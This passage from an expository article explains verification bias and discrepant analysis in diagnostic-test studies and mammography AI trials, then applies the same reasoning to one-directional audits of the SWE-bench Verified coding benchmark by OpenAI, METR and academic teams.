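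The methods did less well when few patients were ill. With 200 patients, of whom 10% were ill, and a true sensitivity of 90%, the estimates from the Begg–Greenes correction and weighting both averaged 83.0%, and those from multiple imputation averaged 77.7%. Part of this shortfall arose because the simulation discarded every data set in which the test missed no ill patients, so the average was only 87.4% even when every patient was verified. But imputation still seems the most fragile of the three methods, because its results depend on the model. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* compared three screening tests for prostate cancer, and one version of imputation assigned no significant cancers to unverified men, so it left the sensitivities unchanged.

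The correction can greatly change estimates from real data. Arifin and Yusof reanalysed an old study of diaphanography, a technique that shines light through the breast to look for cancer. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. The correction lowered the sensitivity from 78.8% to 29.2% and raised the specificity from 80.0% to 97.3%. The exact figure of 29.2% is unreliable, though, because the correction estimates all the missed cancers in the study from the few that the biopsies found, which number only seven judging by the uncorrected percentages. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 45% by Begg and Greenes's formula, and from 18% to 55% when the researchers resampled the data and used weighting.

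### When checking depends on the truth

All of these corrections rest on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that ill and healthy patients with the same test result are equally likely to have the biopsy. The second, called positivity, is that every group of patients has some chance of a biopsy.

The missing-at-random assumption often fails because doctors have reasons besides the test result to suspect disease. Suppose 100 of the 830 negative patients in the example have symptoms, and ten of the 20 missed patients are among them. Doctors biopsy half of the patients with symptoms and find five who are ill. They biopsy a tenth of the 730 without symptoms and find one. Together, that is six ill patients in 123 biopsies, or 4.9%. Applied to all 830, that rate suggests about 40 missed patients and a sensitivity of 66%.

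The remedy is to apply the correction separately to patients with and without symptoms. Five in 50 becomes ten in 100, one in 73 becomes ten in 730, and the sensitivity is 80% again. This works only if somebody recorded the symptoms. If doctors chose patients on an impression they never wrote down, nobody can tell from the data how much those patients differ from the rest. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 51 statistical methods for studies with incomplete verification, and some of these allow the checking to depend on whether the patient has the disease. But they need further assumptions about that dependence, which the same data can rarely confirm.

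A correction for verification bias can be far off. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) evaluates a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a thin needle. Nearly all lumps with a positive result went on to histology, the examination of a tissue sample. Of the 771 lumps with a negative result, 139 had histology, 472 had follow-up imaging instead, and 160 were lost to follow-up. Sensitivity is 97% if histology and follow-up are treated as equally good. With histology as the only standard, the Begg–Greenes correction gives 86%. Multiple imputation, which also took account of age and imaging results, gives 87%.

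The follow-up results suggest that the lower figures are too low. Of the 139 negative lumps that had histology, 24 (17%) were cancerous. The correction applies that rate to the other 632 negative lumps and adds 109 missed cancers. At that rate, about 80 of the 472 lumps under follow-up would have been malignant, but follow-up found only one. El Chamieh and colleagues put the sensitivity of follow-up at around 85%, so it is unlikely to have missed nearly all of them. More likely, doctors ordered histology for the negative lumps that worried them for other reasons, and cancer was more common in those lumps than in the rest. The true sensitivity is therefore probably much closer to 97% than to 86%.

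### Why no correction can repair a one-directional audit

A strictly one-directional audit violates positivity. Suppose none of the 830 patients who tested negative has a biopsy. Every patient with a known diagnosis then tested positive, so the naive sensitivity is 100% and the naive specificity is 0%. The Begg–Greenes correction needs the proportion of biopsied negative patients who are ill, which is now zero divided by zero. Weighting fails because there are no biopsied negative patients to represent the rest. Imputation software may still fill in the 830 missing diagnoses, but only by applying a pattern it found among positive patients to negative ones.

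The same is true of disagreements between an AI and a human. If an auditor checks only AI wins, AI losses have no chance of being checked, and the auditor can't estimate how many of them have the wrong verdict by reweighting the wins. Checking even a few losses at random makes a correction possible. In the earlier constructed example, 15 of the 50 AI losses had the wrong verdict. An auditor who checked ten losses at random would find about three wrong verdicts. Each checked loss represents five losses, so the estimate would be about 15.

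Without new checks, a researcher can only set bounds or try out assumptions. If anywhere between none and all of the 830 negative patients could be ill, the sensitivity lies between 8.8% and 100%, and the specificity between 0% and 90.2%. Those bounds are too wide to be of much use. A sensitivity analysis (the name has nothing to do with a test's sensitivity) shows what follows from more plausible values:

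| Assumed share of negative patients who are ill | Missed patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 8 | 91% | 90.1% |
| 2.4% (the true share) | 20 | 80% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 42 | 66% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 83 | 49% | 89.2% |

If the disease is rare among patients who test negative, its exact rate among them hardly affects the specificity. A researcher with good reason to think it is rare can therefore estimate specificity quite well by checking only the patients who test positive. Sensitivity, however, depends almost entirely on the rate of disease among patients who test negative, which nobody has measured.

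### Why a handful of checks may not be enough

Checking a few negative patients at random satisfies both assumptions, but the corrected sensitivity can still be so imprecise that it is almost useless. In the example, each of the 20 missed patients has a one-in-ten chance of a biopsy, so on average two are biopsied. There is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none are, in which case the corrected sensitivity is 100%. It is 89% if one is biopsied and 67% if four are.

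Cronin and Vickers give a similar example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many cancers those 40 biopsies reveal:

| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies after a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
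| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One different biopsy result, in a study of 500 people, can move the estimate by 10 points or more.

Cronin and Vickers then simulated a study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, using a screening test with a true AUC of 0.750. About 10% of the people had the definitive test, and those with high screening scores were more likely to have it. When they drew five different selections from the same data, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852. Over 2,000 repetitions the average was 0.758, so the correction removed nearly all of the bias. But single results were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test. The 95% confidence intervals were also too narrow, and only 77% contained the true value.

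Verifying more people helped only if enough of them had low scores. The simulations varied both the share of people verified and the way in which the checks were spread:

| Share verified | Who had the definitive test | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mainly people with high scores | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | People across the whole range, almost evenly | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
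| 60% | Mainly people with high scores, but many with low ones | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest four tenths of scores | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

Checking 10% of people, spread almost evenly across scores, gave more reliable estimates than checking 60% and neglecting those with low scores. An audit therefore cannot make up for a lack of checks in one direction by doing many in the other.

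Published studies have had this problem. One study of a test for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and it found no cases that the test had missed. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. In a study of PSA in men under 60, one cancer among some 2,300 men with very low levels would have reduced the corrected AUC from 0.86 to about 0.78. Results from a separate trial, which took biopsies regardless of PSA level, suggest that such a group would contain well over 100 cancers.

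The corrected estimate was much more stable in a large study of heart scans, although fewer than 2% of its negative patients had the definitive test. Those tests found 32 missed cases. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40. Stability depends on the number of missed cases found, and testing a small percentage of a large group can find enough. When none are found, the usual method of measuring uncertainty by resampling the data also fails, because no resample can contain a missed case that is not in the data.

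### AI screening studies in which human readers decide who is tested

In studies of AI in cancer screening, whether a patient gets the definitive test usually depends on the human reader's decision, not the AI's. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial AI program alongside routine screening in the Aberdeen area. Two human readers, with a third to settle disputes, assessed the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the AI's results. The women they recalled had further tests, which found 106 cancers.

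The AI flagged another 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Because the human decision was the default, these cases counted as AI losses. Before any further tests, two or three senior readers looked at the mammograms again, this time with the AI's marks on them, and in 63% of cases they took no more than 30 seconds. They recalled 55 women, and 11 of these had cancer. The other 1,290 had no further tests, so 11 is the minimum number of cancers among the 1,345.

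The senior readers recalled the 55 women who seemed most likely to have cancer, so the diagnoses of the rest are not missing at random, and the cancer rate among the 55 should not be applied to all 1,345. One in five of the 55 had cancer, and the same rate among all 1,345 would mean 269 cancers. Adding the 106 from routine screening gives 34 per 1,000 women. Kelly and colleagues counted about 17 per 1,000 in British screening, even when they included every cancer that came to light over 39 months.

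Some of the 1,290 may also have had cancer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which used old mammograms with known outcomes, human panels overruled 2,400 recalls by an AI. Of these women, 93 (about 4%) had a cancer that doctors found at that screening or in the following 39 months. The AI had marked the right place in about half of these cases. The rate may well differ in Aberdeen, where the AI and the procedure were different, but even a small fraction of that rate would double the count of 11.

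de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give the true sensitivity of the readers or the AI until three years of follow-up are complete. Their main comparison does not need it. Routine reading found 106 cancers, and routine reading plus the AI-prompted review found 117, which is 10.4% more. To turn these counts into sensitivities, one would divide both by the same unknown total, and that total cancels out of the ratio. The ratio describes people and AI working together, however. It cannot show how the AI would perform alone, because most of its alerts never led to a test.

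When researchers run an AI on old mammograms, none of its alerts leads to a test. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* names verification bias as a limitation for this reason, and warns that the results may favour the human readers. The data of Warren and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. The table counts a cancer as caught if either member of the pair recalled the woman, before any panel reviewed the case:

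| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Caught by two human readers | Caught by the first reader or the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 352 | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 34.0% |

The human readers' 100.0% is true by definition, because screening can find a cancer only if a reader recalls the woman. A study that counted only these 352 cancers could never show an AI catching one that the readers had missed. When the later cancers are included, the pair with the AI has clearly higher sensitivity, although it also raised more false alarms. Most of this advantage disappeared after the panels' review, when overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it.

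The choice of standard matters just as much for an AI on its own. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's program had a sensitivity of 91.3% if only cancers found at screening are counted, and 54.1% if cancers found later are included. The lower figure is more favourable to the AI, because the first human reader scored only 43.7% on the same standard. The program flagged about 280 of the 1,125 cancers that were found later.

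Follow-up does not fully establish whether the AI's alerts were correct. Among the cancers the AI flagged, its marks matched the exact location in only 58% of those that appeared between screenings and 53% of those found at the next screening. Follow-up can also miss cancers that an AI found, because human readers again decide whom to recall at the next screening. If they miss a cancer twice and it causes no symptoms in the meantime, the AI's correct alert still counts as a false alarm.

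## Re-testing only the discordant results

Microbiologists argued over a similar shortcut in the 1990s, when new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, began to outperform the older method they were judged against. That method was culture, which means growing live bacteria from a patient's sample. Culture rarely gives false positives, but it misses many infections, partly because the bacteria can die on the way to the laboratory. The new tests copied the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect, so they could find infections from much smaller amounts of it.

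These tests came back positive for many patients whose cultures were negative. Laboratories treated culture as correct by default, so they counted each of these results as a false positive, even if the new test had found a real infection. They therefore re-tested these samples by a third method. If it confirmed the infection, they reclassified the patient as infected. They then recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity. This procedure is called discrepant analysis because disagreements between two tests are known as discrepant or discordant results. Some laboratories also re-tested samples that were positive on culture and negative on the new test, but they did not re-test samples on which the two tests agreed.

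### The chlamydia dispute

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this procedure makes the DNA tests look more accurate than they are, even if the third method never makes a mistake. An infection that both culture and the new test miss is never re-tested, so it stays in the table as a correct negative result. William Miller and Alexander McAdam also criticised the method. The critics' main objection was that the new test's result helps determine which samples are re-tested, and re-testing can only improve its score. The third method was also often another DNA test, which might repeat the first one's mistakes. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the bias and found that it usually favours the new test.

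But laboratories that skipped the re-tests had to trust culture, which could cause much larger errors. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which errors in the comparison method make a test's sensitivity appear to be 67.1% when it is actually 98%. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) compared the errors from both approaches for DNA tests of this kind and partly defended discrepant analysis. They found that its error in specificity was small, and often smaller than the error from trusting culture. Its estimate of sensitivity was less reliable because it depended on how often culture gave a false positive.

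For example, suppose 1,000 people, 100 of whom have chlamydia, are tested with both a new test and culture. The new test finds 90 infections and gives false positives for nine of the 900 uninfected people, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%. Culture finds 70 infections, 63 of which the new test also finds. Both tests miss three infections. A perfect adjudicator then checks only the 36 samples that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, and confirms 27 infections.

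| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| *True values* | *90.0%* | *99.0%* |
| **If culture has no false positives** | | |
| Compared with culture | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| After re-testing | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| **If culture has nine false positives** | | |
| Compared with culture | 79.7% | 96.1% |
| After re-testing | 84.9% | 99.0% |

Re-testing corrects the specificity almost completely in both situations. The 27 confirmed infections no longer count as false alarms, and the three infections that both tests missed hardly matter among 900 healthy people. Those three matter more for sensitivity, because there are only 100 infected people. If culture has no false positives, re-testing raises the sensitivity estimate from the correct 90% to almost 93%.

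The second situation assumes that culture gives false positives for nine healthy people, perhaps because of contaminated samples, and that the new test correctly gives all nine a negative result. Each of them then counts as an infection that the new test missed. Re-testing doesn't correct this, because only samples that are positive on the new test go to the adjudicator. The estimate is 5 points too low, though still better than the 79.7% from trusting culture. Lowering culture's specificity by one percentage point has moved the estimate by 8 points, from too high to too low.

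The example also assumes that the two tests miss infections independently, but both may well miss an infection if the sample contains very few bacteria. Suppose the new test finds all 70 infections that culture found, but only 20 of the 30 that culture missed. If culture has no false positives, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 100% both before and after the re-tests, even though it misses ten infections.

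Hawkins and colleagues, a statistician and two employees of the test manufacturer Becton Dickinson, took a position between the two camps. They concluded that re-testing always raises the estimates but doesn't always make them worse. If errors in the comparison method had lowered the estimates, re-testing may bring them closer to the truth. Which estimate is better depends on how many errors of each kind there are, and a laboratory that re-tests only disagreements can't know that.

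### The FDA's 220 subjects

The FDA convened four of its advisory panels to discuss the problem in February 1998, issued a draft in 2003 and published its final advice four years later. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rejects discrepant analysis as "just a more complicated wrong solution". It illustrates the problem with an invented study of 220 people who take a new test and an imperfect established one, here called the comparator. The last two columns show what a reference standard would find if everyone had it:

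| Result | People | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the comparator positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both tests negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| Total | 220 | 51 | 169 |

The new test is positive for 44 of the 51 ill people and negative for 168 of the 169 healthy ones, so its true sensitivity and specificity are 86.3% and 99.4%. A laboratory that has only the comparator's results would calculate 40/44 and 171/176, or 90.9% and 97.2%. The laboratory might then re-test all nine disagreements with the reference standard. The five people who were positive only on the new test are all ill, so they move to the "both positive" row. Of the four who were positive only on the comparator, three are healthy and move to the "both negative" row. The revised figures are 45/46 and 174/174, or 97.8% and 100%.

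The FDA example can also show what happens if the laboratory re-tests in only one direction. The last column of the table below gives the new test's lead, which is the number of people it classifies correctly minus the number the comparator classifies correctly.

| People re-tested | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | New test's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 97.2% | −9 |
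| Five positive only on the new test | 91.8% | 100% | +1 |
| Four negative only on the new test | 97.6% | 97.2% | −3 |
| All nine | 97.8% | 100% | +7 |
| *True values* | *86.3%* | *99.4%* | *+7* |

The sensitivity estimate is already 4.6 points too high before any re-test. The comparator missed 11 ill people, and the new test missed six of the same people, so six of its seven misses are counted as correct negatives. Re-testing all nine disagreements makes the estimate 11.5 points too high. Re-testing does improve the specificity estimate, which goes from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high. Green, Black and Johnson described the same pattern of usable specificity and unreliable sensitivity.

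Re-testing in either direction makes the new test look better. Before re-testing, the comparator's answer counts as correct in every disagreement, so all nine are losses for the new test, and correcting a loss can only help it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that auditing only an AI's wins makes it look worse, because here the new test has no wins to audit. In the last column, re-testing only one group understates the new test's lead because the other group's wrongly counted losses remain.

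Re-testing all nine gives the exact lead but the worst estimate of sensitivity in the table, because the laboratory still counts as healthy the six ill people whom both tests missed.

### Why apparent agreement can only rise

When an adjudicator sides with the new test, the laboratory changes the comparator's result to match; otherwise, it leaves both results as they are. This can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, because nobody re-tests the agreements. In the example of 220 people, overall agreement rises from 211 (95.9%) to 219 (99.5%).

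This happens however accurate the adjudicator is. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. On average, coin flips would settle four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, raising the agreement to about 98% and the apparent sensitivity from 90.9% to about 95.5%, even though they provide no information about anyone's health. A rise in these figures after re-testing is therefore no evidence that the new test is good. The important figure is how often the adjudicator sided with each test, which the revised percentages don't show.

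Similarly, if people correct an answer key only on questions where an AI model disagreed with it, the model's score can rise but not fall.

The guidance also objects that it is unclear what the revised percentages measure. The new test is compared with the reference standard for the nine people who were re-tested, and with the comparator for the other 211. A figure of 97.8% therefore describes agreement with a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend partly on the new test's own results.

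### How much more often the new test is right

Re-testing only the disagreements can show how much more accurate one test is overall, although the FDA warns that it can't. In the FDA's own example, the new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements and the comparator in one, so the new test is right for exactly seven more people, a lead of 3.2 percentage points.

The warning is correct for nearly everything else a laboratory might want to report. For example, the new test makes eight errors in total and the comparator makes 15, slightly less than twice as many. The tests share seven of these errors, and re-testing only the disagreements misses them. Among the nine disagreements, the new test makes one error and the comparator eight, so the comparator appears to make eight times as many.

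Sensitivity has a similar problem. Among the disagreements, the new test correctly identifies five ill people and the comparator one. There are 51 ill people in total, so the new test's sensitivity is 4/51, or 7.8 percentage points, higher. But a laboratory that has re-tested only the disagreements knows of just six ill people, and the total could be anywhere from 6 to 217. The difference in sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 1.8 to 67 points. For specificity, the new test correctly identifies three more healthy people, but the laboratory has no reliable total of healthy people to divide by.

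According to a more careful statement in an appendix to the guidance, the relative size of the difference is unknown unless the laboratory has reference results for everyone or knows how common the illness is. If the laboratory knew only that 51 people were ill, it could calculate that the new test's sensitivity is 7.8 percentage points higher and its specificity 1.8 points higher. It still couldn't calculate either test's own sensitivity, because it wouldn't know how many of the 40 people with two positive results were really ill.

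The lead in accuracy is exact for the people in the study but may not hold for other groups. To show how much the lead depends on the mix of patients, the FDA repeats its example with the same 51 ill people and four times as many healthy ones, keeping each test's true sensitivity and specificity the same. The new test now classifies 16 more people correctly than the other test, out of 727, so its lead shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

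The larger group also changes the new test's apparent sensitivity, although its true sensitivity is still 86.3%. With more healthy people, the comparator produces more false alarms, and each one that the new test avoids is counted as a miss by the new test. The apparent sensitivity falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, 9.5 points too low. Re-testing all the disagreements would raise it to 98.0%, 11.7 points too high. Neither figure is a useful estimate of sensitivity, and a reader might wrongly assume that the re-tested one is better.

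### What laboratories do now

The FDA advises laboratories without a reference standard to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". The arithmetic is the same, but the agreement terms don't imply that the results were checked against the truth. The FDA also advises laboratories to publish the original table and, if they re-test disagreements, to report the outcomes separately and leave the table unchanged. Repeating one of the two original tests provides no useful information about accuracy, and a third test that is not a reference standard provides little.

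Under the guidance, laboratories that want true sensitivity and specificity must use a reference standard as the adjudicator and check at least some of the agreements with it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend the same remedy. In their review of statistical methods, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list several modified versions of discrepant analysis, but they note that experts typically advise against the original.

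In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023) show how a laboratory can investigate disagreements without changing its original results. The panel uses DNA to test joint fluid for 31 kinds of microbe. The team compared it with culture on 1,544 samples and found a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.6%. They then ran additional tests on the disagreements, some of which were over genes for antibiotic resistance. These tests supported the panel in 76 of the 79 cases where it had found something that the comparison method had not. In the 20 cases where culture had found a microbe and the panel had not, the tests supported culture 14 times and the panel twice, and were inconclusive four times.

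Esteban and colleagues published these outcomes in a separate table and did not recalculate the panel's performance. If they had reclassified the confirmed results, the panel's sensitivity would have risen to about 93% or 94%. Readers can still see that culture probably missed many infections, but the number that both methods missed is unknown, and a revised percentage would have suggested otherwise.

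Other laboratories publish the agreement figures from both before and after re-testing. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one on 2,000 swabs. For the virus that causes COVID-19, the two tests disagreed on 29 swabs, and the new test's positive agreement with the established one was 88.3%. The team ran a third test on those 29 swabs, and positive agreement rose to 94.0% when they used the majority result of the three tests as the standard.

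A coin flip in place of the third test would also have given about 94% on average, so the rise is not evidence of the new test's accuracy, though the third test may still have been better than a coin flip. The split among the 29 swabs is more informative, and it was close to even. The third test agreed with the new test on 16 and with the established test on 13. In the majority vote, the new test's results also help determine the standard it is measured against, a flaw that the FDA guidance warns about.

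The majority result was not necessarily correct either. The vote rejected 14 positive results for influenza A that only the new test had found. Pryce and colleagues sequenced the genetic material that the new test had copied from these samples and found influenza A in all 14, although only one sample was positive again when they repeated the test. The amounts of virus were so small that any test might detect it on one run and miss it on the next. The sequencing was also one-directional, because it did not cover the five influenza A results that were positive only on the established test, which the vote had also rejected. The team did not change the percentages after the sequencing.

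Weissfeld, Baselski and colleagues (2024), in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, write that laboratories still commonly report this kind of re-testing, although it favours the new test and experts discourage it. Even chlamydia researchers still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a 2022 study from Chinese hospitals, compared two DNA tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, used DNA sequencing to settle their disagreements and recalculated the results. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing agreed with the test under evaluation in only three of 11 disagreements, yet that test's recalculated sensitivity was 100%. An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure, because the team sequenced only the disagreements.

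Once published, such figures can mislead people who rely on them. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a 2019 systematic review of DNA-based tests for the same two infections, warns that studies favouring vaginal swabs over urine and cervical samples may have overestimated the tests' accuracy because they used discrepant analysis. Neither infection has a perfect reference test, so the review assesses performance against "patient infection status", a diagnosis that combines the results of several tests. The FDA accepts that such a combination may be reasonable, but only if the new test's result is not used in it or in deciding who gets another test.

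## AI benchmarks audited only on failures or only on passes

Like the laboratories that relied on culture, developers of AI models often measure performance against a standard that is sometimes wrong. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task gives the AI the code of a real open-source project and a user's report of a problem, called an issue. The AI writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and the patch passes if it succeeds on hidden tests. The project's developers wrote these tests to check that their own fix solved the problem and broke nothing else.

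In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, describes these tasks as mainly simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects. Several teams have since audited the benchmark. Most looked only at failures or only at passes, and they disagreed about whether the scores are too low or too high.

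### What a pass means

The tests can be wrong about a patch in two ways:

| | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is correct** | Rightly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
| **Patch is wrong** | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected |

An AI that submits a patch is in effect claiming that the patch fixes the issue. A pass is an agreement between the AI and the human-written tests, so a wrong patch that passes is an error they share. A failed patch counts as an AI loss, and as with any answer key, no result counts as an AI win.

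Shared errors cancel out of a comparison between an AI and a human, but a benchmark score belongs to the AI alone, so they count in full:

correct patches = passes − wrongly accepted patches + wrongly rejected patches

An audit of failures can only raise the score, because the only errors it can find are wrongly rejected patches. Auditing passes lowers the score if it changes it at all, since any errors found are wrongly accepted patches.

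### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team re-checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

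In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the task doesn't describe. For instance, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other flaws.

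The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, but the audit did not cover the other 362, so the true number could be anything from 82 to 444. The audit also does not show how much the 82 flawed tasks changed a model's score, because the engineers judged the tasks rather than the patches, and a model can fail an unfair task with a patch that is wrong anyway.

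Models can also pass unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around that version, so it had probably seen the real fix, or notes about it, during training. Those 31 passes add 6.2 percentage points to its score, and an audit of failures alone would have left them all in. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

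### Why hard tasks are not typical

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows why the 59.4% should not be applied to the whole benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two AI models compared every check in the tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, the models wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. A flaw counted only if a fix that followed a reasonable reading of the issue failed the tests.

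In a sample of 512 tasks, a small AI model failed 77 in all eight of its attempts. Of these, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model solved at least once and 28% (142 tasks) of the whole sample. Someone who audited only the 77 and assumed the rest were similar would have overestimated the share of tasks with such a test by a factor of more than two and a half.

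A test that rejects correct work makes a task hard, so choosing the hardest tasks also selects the worst tests. The AI models' judgment doesn't seem to have created the pattern, because human labels for the same pool of tasks show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. The exact ratio may not carry over to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks engineers had already screened. But 59.4% is probably much too high for the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out.

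Wrongly accepted patches, by contrast, occur at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that had passed, and counted one as wrong only if both AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong, and for another 37.3% the models did not agree that the patch was correct. The share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% at each difficulty level. An auditor who looks only at hard tasks will therefore find many of the unfair tests but few of the weak ones.

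### Audits of patches that passed

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on passing patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% failed. They then used a language model to write tests to distinguish the patches from the human fixes, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behaviour is not always wrong, and when the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. From these results, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that scores were about 6 points too high.

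Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, made the tests stricter. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. It then produced patches that were subtly wrong but still passed, and added tests to catch them. In one task, for example, a database tool has to convert passwords to text. The original tests only used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a different kind of password.

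The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. No system's score could rise, because Yu and colleagues re-tested only patches that had already passed. The new tests may reject some correct patches, although the team tried to loosen any tests that depended on details of the human fix.

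It is unclear whether 62.2% is closer to the truth than 78.8%. The top system lost 83 of its 394 passes, and OpenAI found 82 tasks with flaws that mostly lead to wrong rejections. In the extreme case where the system's patches for all 82 were correct but rejected, counting them as passes would raise its score back to 78.6%. The real correction is surely smaller, though neither audit can show by how much, because the system may have passed some of these tasks and failed others with bad patches.

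### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one into the project. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were human.

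Although all 47 human patches had once been merged, the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge in 34% of tasks scores 50%. The maintainers would have turned down between half and two thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests, a rate that falls to about half after this scaling.

"Mergeable" is a stricter standard than "correct". The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Scaling by the human rate removes some of this strictness, though it assumes that maintainers are equally fussy about AI and human patches. The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave that uncertainty out. The "half" is therefore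 not an estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. The more a standard demands, the more passes it overturns:

| Standard for a patch that passed | Share that fell short |
|---|---|
| Passes all of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| Correct, judged partly by hand (Wang and colleagues) | about 11% |
| Passes stricter, AI-written tests (Yu and colleagues) | 19.8% |
| Maintainers would merge it, scaled by the human rate (METR) | about half |

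The rows also cover different AI systems, so the standard does not explain all of the differences.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found dozens of tasks whose tests reject correct work, which contradicts that assumption. METR did make a small check of failed patches. Its appendix lists 265 AI patches that had passed, so the other 31 of the 296 appear to be failed patches that maintainers saw in a pilot and a later check. These 31 covered 27 tasks, and a maintainer would have merged a patch that the tests had rejected in only one of them. Correcting for that rate hardly changed METR's results.

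The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI and METR counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks on which the tests would reject some correct patch, while METR counted real patches that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI also chose its tasks because a strong model struggled with them. METR did not pick its 27 tasks at random either, and even if it had, one wrong rejection in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of wrong rejections as high as 19%.

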